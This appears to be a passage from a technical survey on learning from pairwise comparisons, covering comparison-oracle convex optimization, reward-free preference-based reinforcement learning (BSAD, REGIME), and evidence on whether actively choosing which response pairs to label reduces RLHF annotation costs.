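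A line search doesn't need numbers either. If f is convex, the learner can compare two points inside an interval and discard the part beyond the worse one. If the points are placed by the golden-section rule, each comparison shortens the interval by 38%, so 20 error-free comparisons shrink it to less than 1/15,000 of its original length.

Mistakes by the judge make δ hard to choose. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) assumes that the judge is right with the same probability however close the two settings are. With a Bradley-Terry judge, by contrast, the better of two settings that differ by 0.02 in utility wins only 50.5% of the time, and finding the sign with 98% reliability takes about 40,000 answers. A larger δ makes the answers clearer, but the slope may change between the two points.

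### When comparisons match function values

For smooth convex functions and an unerring judge, *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* gives a nearly complete answer. Let L limit how fast the slope can change, let R be the distance from the starting point to a minimum, and let A = LR²/ε. The method in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) estimates the direction of the gradient, searches along that line, and then finds the best point in a two-dimensional plane. It gets within ε of the minimum after at most about

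√A × [d log(2dA) + log²(2A)]

comparisons, whereas the well-known bound for exact function values is d√A evaluations. With 100 parameters and A = 10,000, these are about 155,000 comparisons and 10,000 evaluations, ignoring constants. The ratio of about 15 comes from the logarithms. Two function values are enough to work out one comparison, so a lower bound for function values also applies to comparisons, apart from a factor of two. It proves that the method is optimal up to logarithms when A is between 32 and d².

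A similar result holds under noisy feedback for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved lower bounds for learners that see noisy function values and for learners that see noisy comparisons. Their algorithm uses only comparisons and nearly matches both bounds. A learner that sees noisy values could therefore turn them into comparisons and do almost as well.

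These results are about finding a good final setting. Later work on this subject, called dueling convex optimisation, also considers regret in problems that change from round to round. Barakat reports that Lu and colleagues recovered the standard regret guarantees in 2026 for judges whose reliability depends smoothly on the gap between two options. Barakat studies judges whose answers contain no information about the size of the gap, in games where each player's best choice depends on the others. He proves that ordinary regret can't be determined from these answers, because the same sequence of choices can have zero regret under one set of payoffs and regret proportional to the number of rounds under another, even though both sets lead to the same answer to every comparison.

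Barakat therefore measures regret by the direction a player would prefer to move in, ignoring the size of the gain. One comparison per player per round keeps this regret at about R√(dT)/ν over T rounds. Here R is now the width of the set of choices, d is the number of parameters, and the judge is right with probability 1/2 + ν. With 100 parameters, a width of 1 and a judge who is right 60% of the time, the regret is about 100,000 over a million rounds, or 0.1 per round.

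Comparison-based optimisation is practical when there are few parameters, such as the settings of a machine. For a neural network with eight billion parameters, it would take about 13 billion comparisons for the average direction to have as much signal as noise, and the loss isn't convex. If the parameters control a policy, the judge would also have to compare average performance, because the difference between single runs of each policy may be due to luck.

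### Comparing batches of runs

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, reduce the effect of luck by having the judge compare batches of runs instead of single runs. In one of their examples, the first action earns 10 with probability 10% and slightly less than 1 otherwise, while the second always earns 1. If the lower reward is 0.9, the first action earns 1.81 on average but wins only 10% of comparisons between single runs. When the judge compares batch averages, one run that earns 10 is enough for the first action to win, unless the batches are very large. The first action therefore wins 52% of the time with seven runs per batch and 88% with 20.

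Their algorithm, BSAD, finds the best action in each state by working backwards from the last step, as the methods of Xu and colleagues do. It moves to the previous step as soon as every state has a clearly best action, instead of after a fixed number of runs. It never estimates a reward or the transition probabilities.

For S states, A actions and H steps, the number of runs BSAD needs is at most of order

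SA³H³D² log(1/δ) / (Δ²p²).

Here D is the largest possible total reward, Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and any other, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The probability of reaching the least accessible state, under the policy that reaches it most often, is p. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLHF is "almost no harder" than classic reinforcement learning. The bound for BSAD grows with the number of states at the same rate as the bound they quote for a reward-based algorithm, SAH³ log(1/δ)/(Δ²p), but it is larger by a factor of A²D²/p. With four actions, total rewards of up to 5 and p = 0.1, that factor is 4,000.

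The claim also depends on an unusually capable judge, who watches two batches of runs and always identifies the one with the higher average. BSAD requires only one question per pair of batches, but each takes far longer to answer. In the general guarantee, the batch size grows like D²/Δ². This gives about 150 runs for the example above, although seven would be enough there.

BSAD needs little computation because it only counts wins. In a simulation of a two-step task based on the same example, it learned about as fast as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that sees the rewards. It ran in 0.17 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for Q-learning and 5.9 seconds for Q-learning combined with Wang and colleagues' preference-to-reward interface. With batches of two or four runs, it settled on the wrong policy, as expected from the calculation above. Running times on a task this small are weak evidence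 of running times on larger ones.

### Collecting runs before asking questions

BSAD uses earlier answers to choose what to try next, so the judge has to be available throughout. REGIME, the algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, can send all its questions in one batch because its rule for choosing pairs doesn't use the answers.

The rule works with the average features of each policy's runs, such as the distance a robot covers and the energy it uses. Let v be the difference between the average features of two policies, written as a column of numbers. The learner keeps a matrix M that records which differences it has already covered, and scores each pair of policies by

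vᵀ M⁻¹ v.

The method chooses the pair with the highest score, adds vvᵀ to M, and repeats. M starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. If M starts as the identity itself and every chosen pair differs in only one feature, the score simplifies to the sum, over features, of the squared difference divided by one plus the sum of the squared differences already collected for that feature.

Suppose pair P differs by 2 in distance, pair Q by 1.8 in distance and 0.3 in energy, and pair R by 1 in energy. The scores then develop as follows:

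| Pairs chosen so far | P | Q | R | Next choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4.00 | 3.33 | 1.00 | P |
| P | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.00 | R |
| P, R | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.50 | P |
| P, R, P | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.50 | R |

The learner starts with the largest difference, then moves to energy, about which it has no information. It doesn't select Q in these rounds because P and R already provide what Q would add.

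The scores also explain the earlier bound on the number of questions. With d features, the highest remaining score after N questions is about d/N, up to logarithms. The error in the predicted value difference between any two policies is at most about κ√d times the square root of this score, which is κd/√N. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes about κ²d²/ε² questions.

The number of states and the transition probabilities don't appear in this calculation. They determine how often each policy produces each feature, which the learner can observe in its own runs, so the judge only has to reveal how much each feature is worth. In an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, the judge was asked about every pair of runs, so the algorithm also needed enough questions to learn the transitions, which added a term of S²Ad/ε². With 1,000 states, four actions, ten features, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1,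 and ignoring factors of the horizon, that term is 4 billion, whereas REGIME needs about 260,000 questions. REGIME's bound on the number of runs is still about 4 billion.

The saving depends on having few features. If every state and action has its own unrelated reward, d equals SA and the number of questions grows with the number of states. In linear MDPs, where the transitions are also linear in the features, neither the number of questions nor the number of runs depends on the number of states. The learner can also reuse the same runs with judges who have different goals, as long as all their rewards are linear in the same features. Finding the pair of policies with the highest score can still be very hard computationally, as the previous section explained.

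### Comparing single actions

The same paper proposes a second kind of question to reduce the factor κ². The learner runs a policy up to some step, then shows the judge the current state and two actions. The judge says which action is better, assuming the best possible decisions follow.

The answer then depends on how much value one wrong action loses rather than on the total reward of a run. In the cart example, a fast first step loses 0.15 compared with a slow one if the cart acts optimally afterwards, and a slow last step on a charged battery loses 0.3, while the totals of complete runs differ by up to 0.9. Comparing single actions helps much more in long tasks. With 20 steps that each earn up to 1, it reduces κ² from about 2 × 10^17 to 26 if one mistake never loses more than 1.

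The gain disappears when a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, because one action can then lose the value of a whole run. The questions are also harder, because the judge must know how the best policy would continue after either action, rather than evaluate complete runs. This may be possible for a chess master but not for an ordinary user.

### Choosing informative questions

Developers of language models often have a long list of candidate responses but can pay for judgments on only a few pairs. They can rank the pairs by REGIME's score, with v as the difference between the features of two responses to the same prompt. This takes only routine arithmetic, because the list is finite and there is no search over policies. Das and colleagues' Active Preference Optimization belongs to this family. *CoAct* (2026) describes it as a contextual dueling bandit method (the best option depends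 on the prompt) with a nearly optimal bound on the number of judgments.

The score in the table always increases with the size of the difference, so it can wrongly favour pairs for which the judge's answer is predictable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison adds p(1 − p)vvᵀ to the learner's information about the weights, where v is the difference in features and p is the probability that the better response wins. With one feature whose weight is 1, this is v²p(1 − p). It is close to zero for near-ties, because the feature hardly differs, and for very one-sided pairs, because the answer is almost certain. It is largest when the utilities differ by 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time.

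Researchers disagree about which pairs to have labelled. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties because they are the most ambiguous, and gives a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the problem's difficulty. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, prefer pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Their aims differ somewhat, since learning an accurate reward model requires finding out where its estimates are uncertain, while training a policy directly on the labels also requires those labels to be right. A Bradley-Terry judge picks the worse response 45% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.2, but only 8% of the time when they differ by 2.4.

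A learner improving a policy needs to resolve uncertainty about the reward only where it could change what the policy does. Li and Yan's algorithm and the one in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* therefore compare the current policy's responses with those of a recent one, as described earlier. A learner that only has to rank items with known features can use even fewer comparisons, as Jamieson and Nowak's d log n bound showed.

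### How many labels selection saves

In early work on preference learning with neural networks, Christiano and colleagues (2017) chose questions by training several reward models and asking about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Recent measurements on language models are also mixed. Melikidze and colleagues built a pipeline that estimates its uncertainty about each candidate response and sends only selected pairs for annotation. Models trained on this data matched or outperformed models trained on data collected without active selection, with as little as a sixth of the annotations.

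*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports a larger saving with Gemma models. Its method updates the reward model and the language model continually as answers come in, and uses a network that represents its own uncertainty to choose what to explore. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. At $1 per human judgment, that would save about $180,000.

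Asghari and colleagues also expect one million labels with their method to match one billion with ordinary RLHF, but this is an extrapolation. It implies that each time their method uses ten times as many labels, ordinary RLHF would need about 150 times as many to match it.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion about selection, finding that active selection had little or no advantage over random choice. Its experiments use online DPO, where the model being trained keeps producing new responses for the judge to compare. The result was the same for every judge tested, all of them AI models, including three reward models and GPT-5. The language models being trained were relatively small, and the result may not hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more. The paper also tests only one active selection strategy, which picks prompts by the model's uncertainty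 and then filters pairs by the predicted gap in reward.

These results use different baselines, so they don't necessarily conflict. Asghari and colleagues compare online learning with a fixed dataset, so their tenfold saving includes the benefit of judging the current model's own responses. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the random baseline already has that benefit. The paper's explanation is that modern models know so much at the start, and produce such varied responses, that even random pairs are informative. If so, the saving may come more from collecting fresh comparisons during training than from choosing them carefully.

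Selection also takes computing time, since the model has to generate every candidate response before the learner can decide whether to ask about it. With human judges at $1 or more per answer, even a modest reduction in labels probably justifies the extra computation. With an AI judge at less than a cent per answer, a sixfold reduction on 60,000 comparisons saves at most $500, and generating the extra candidates could use up much of that saving.
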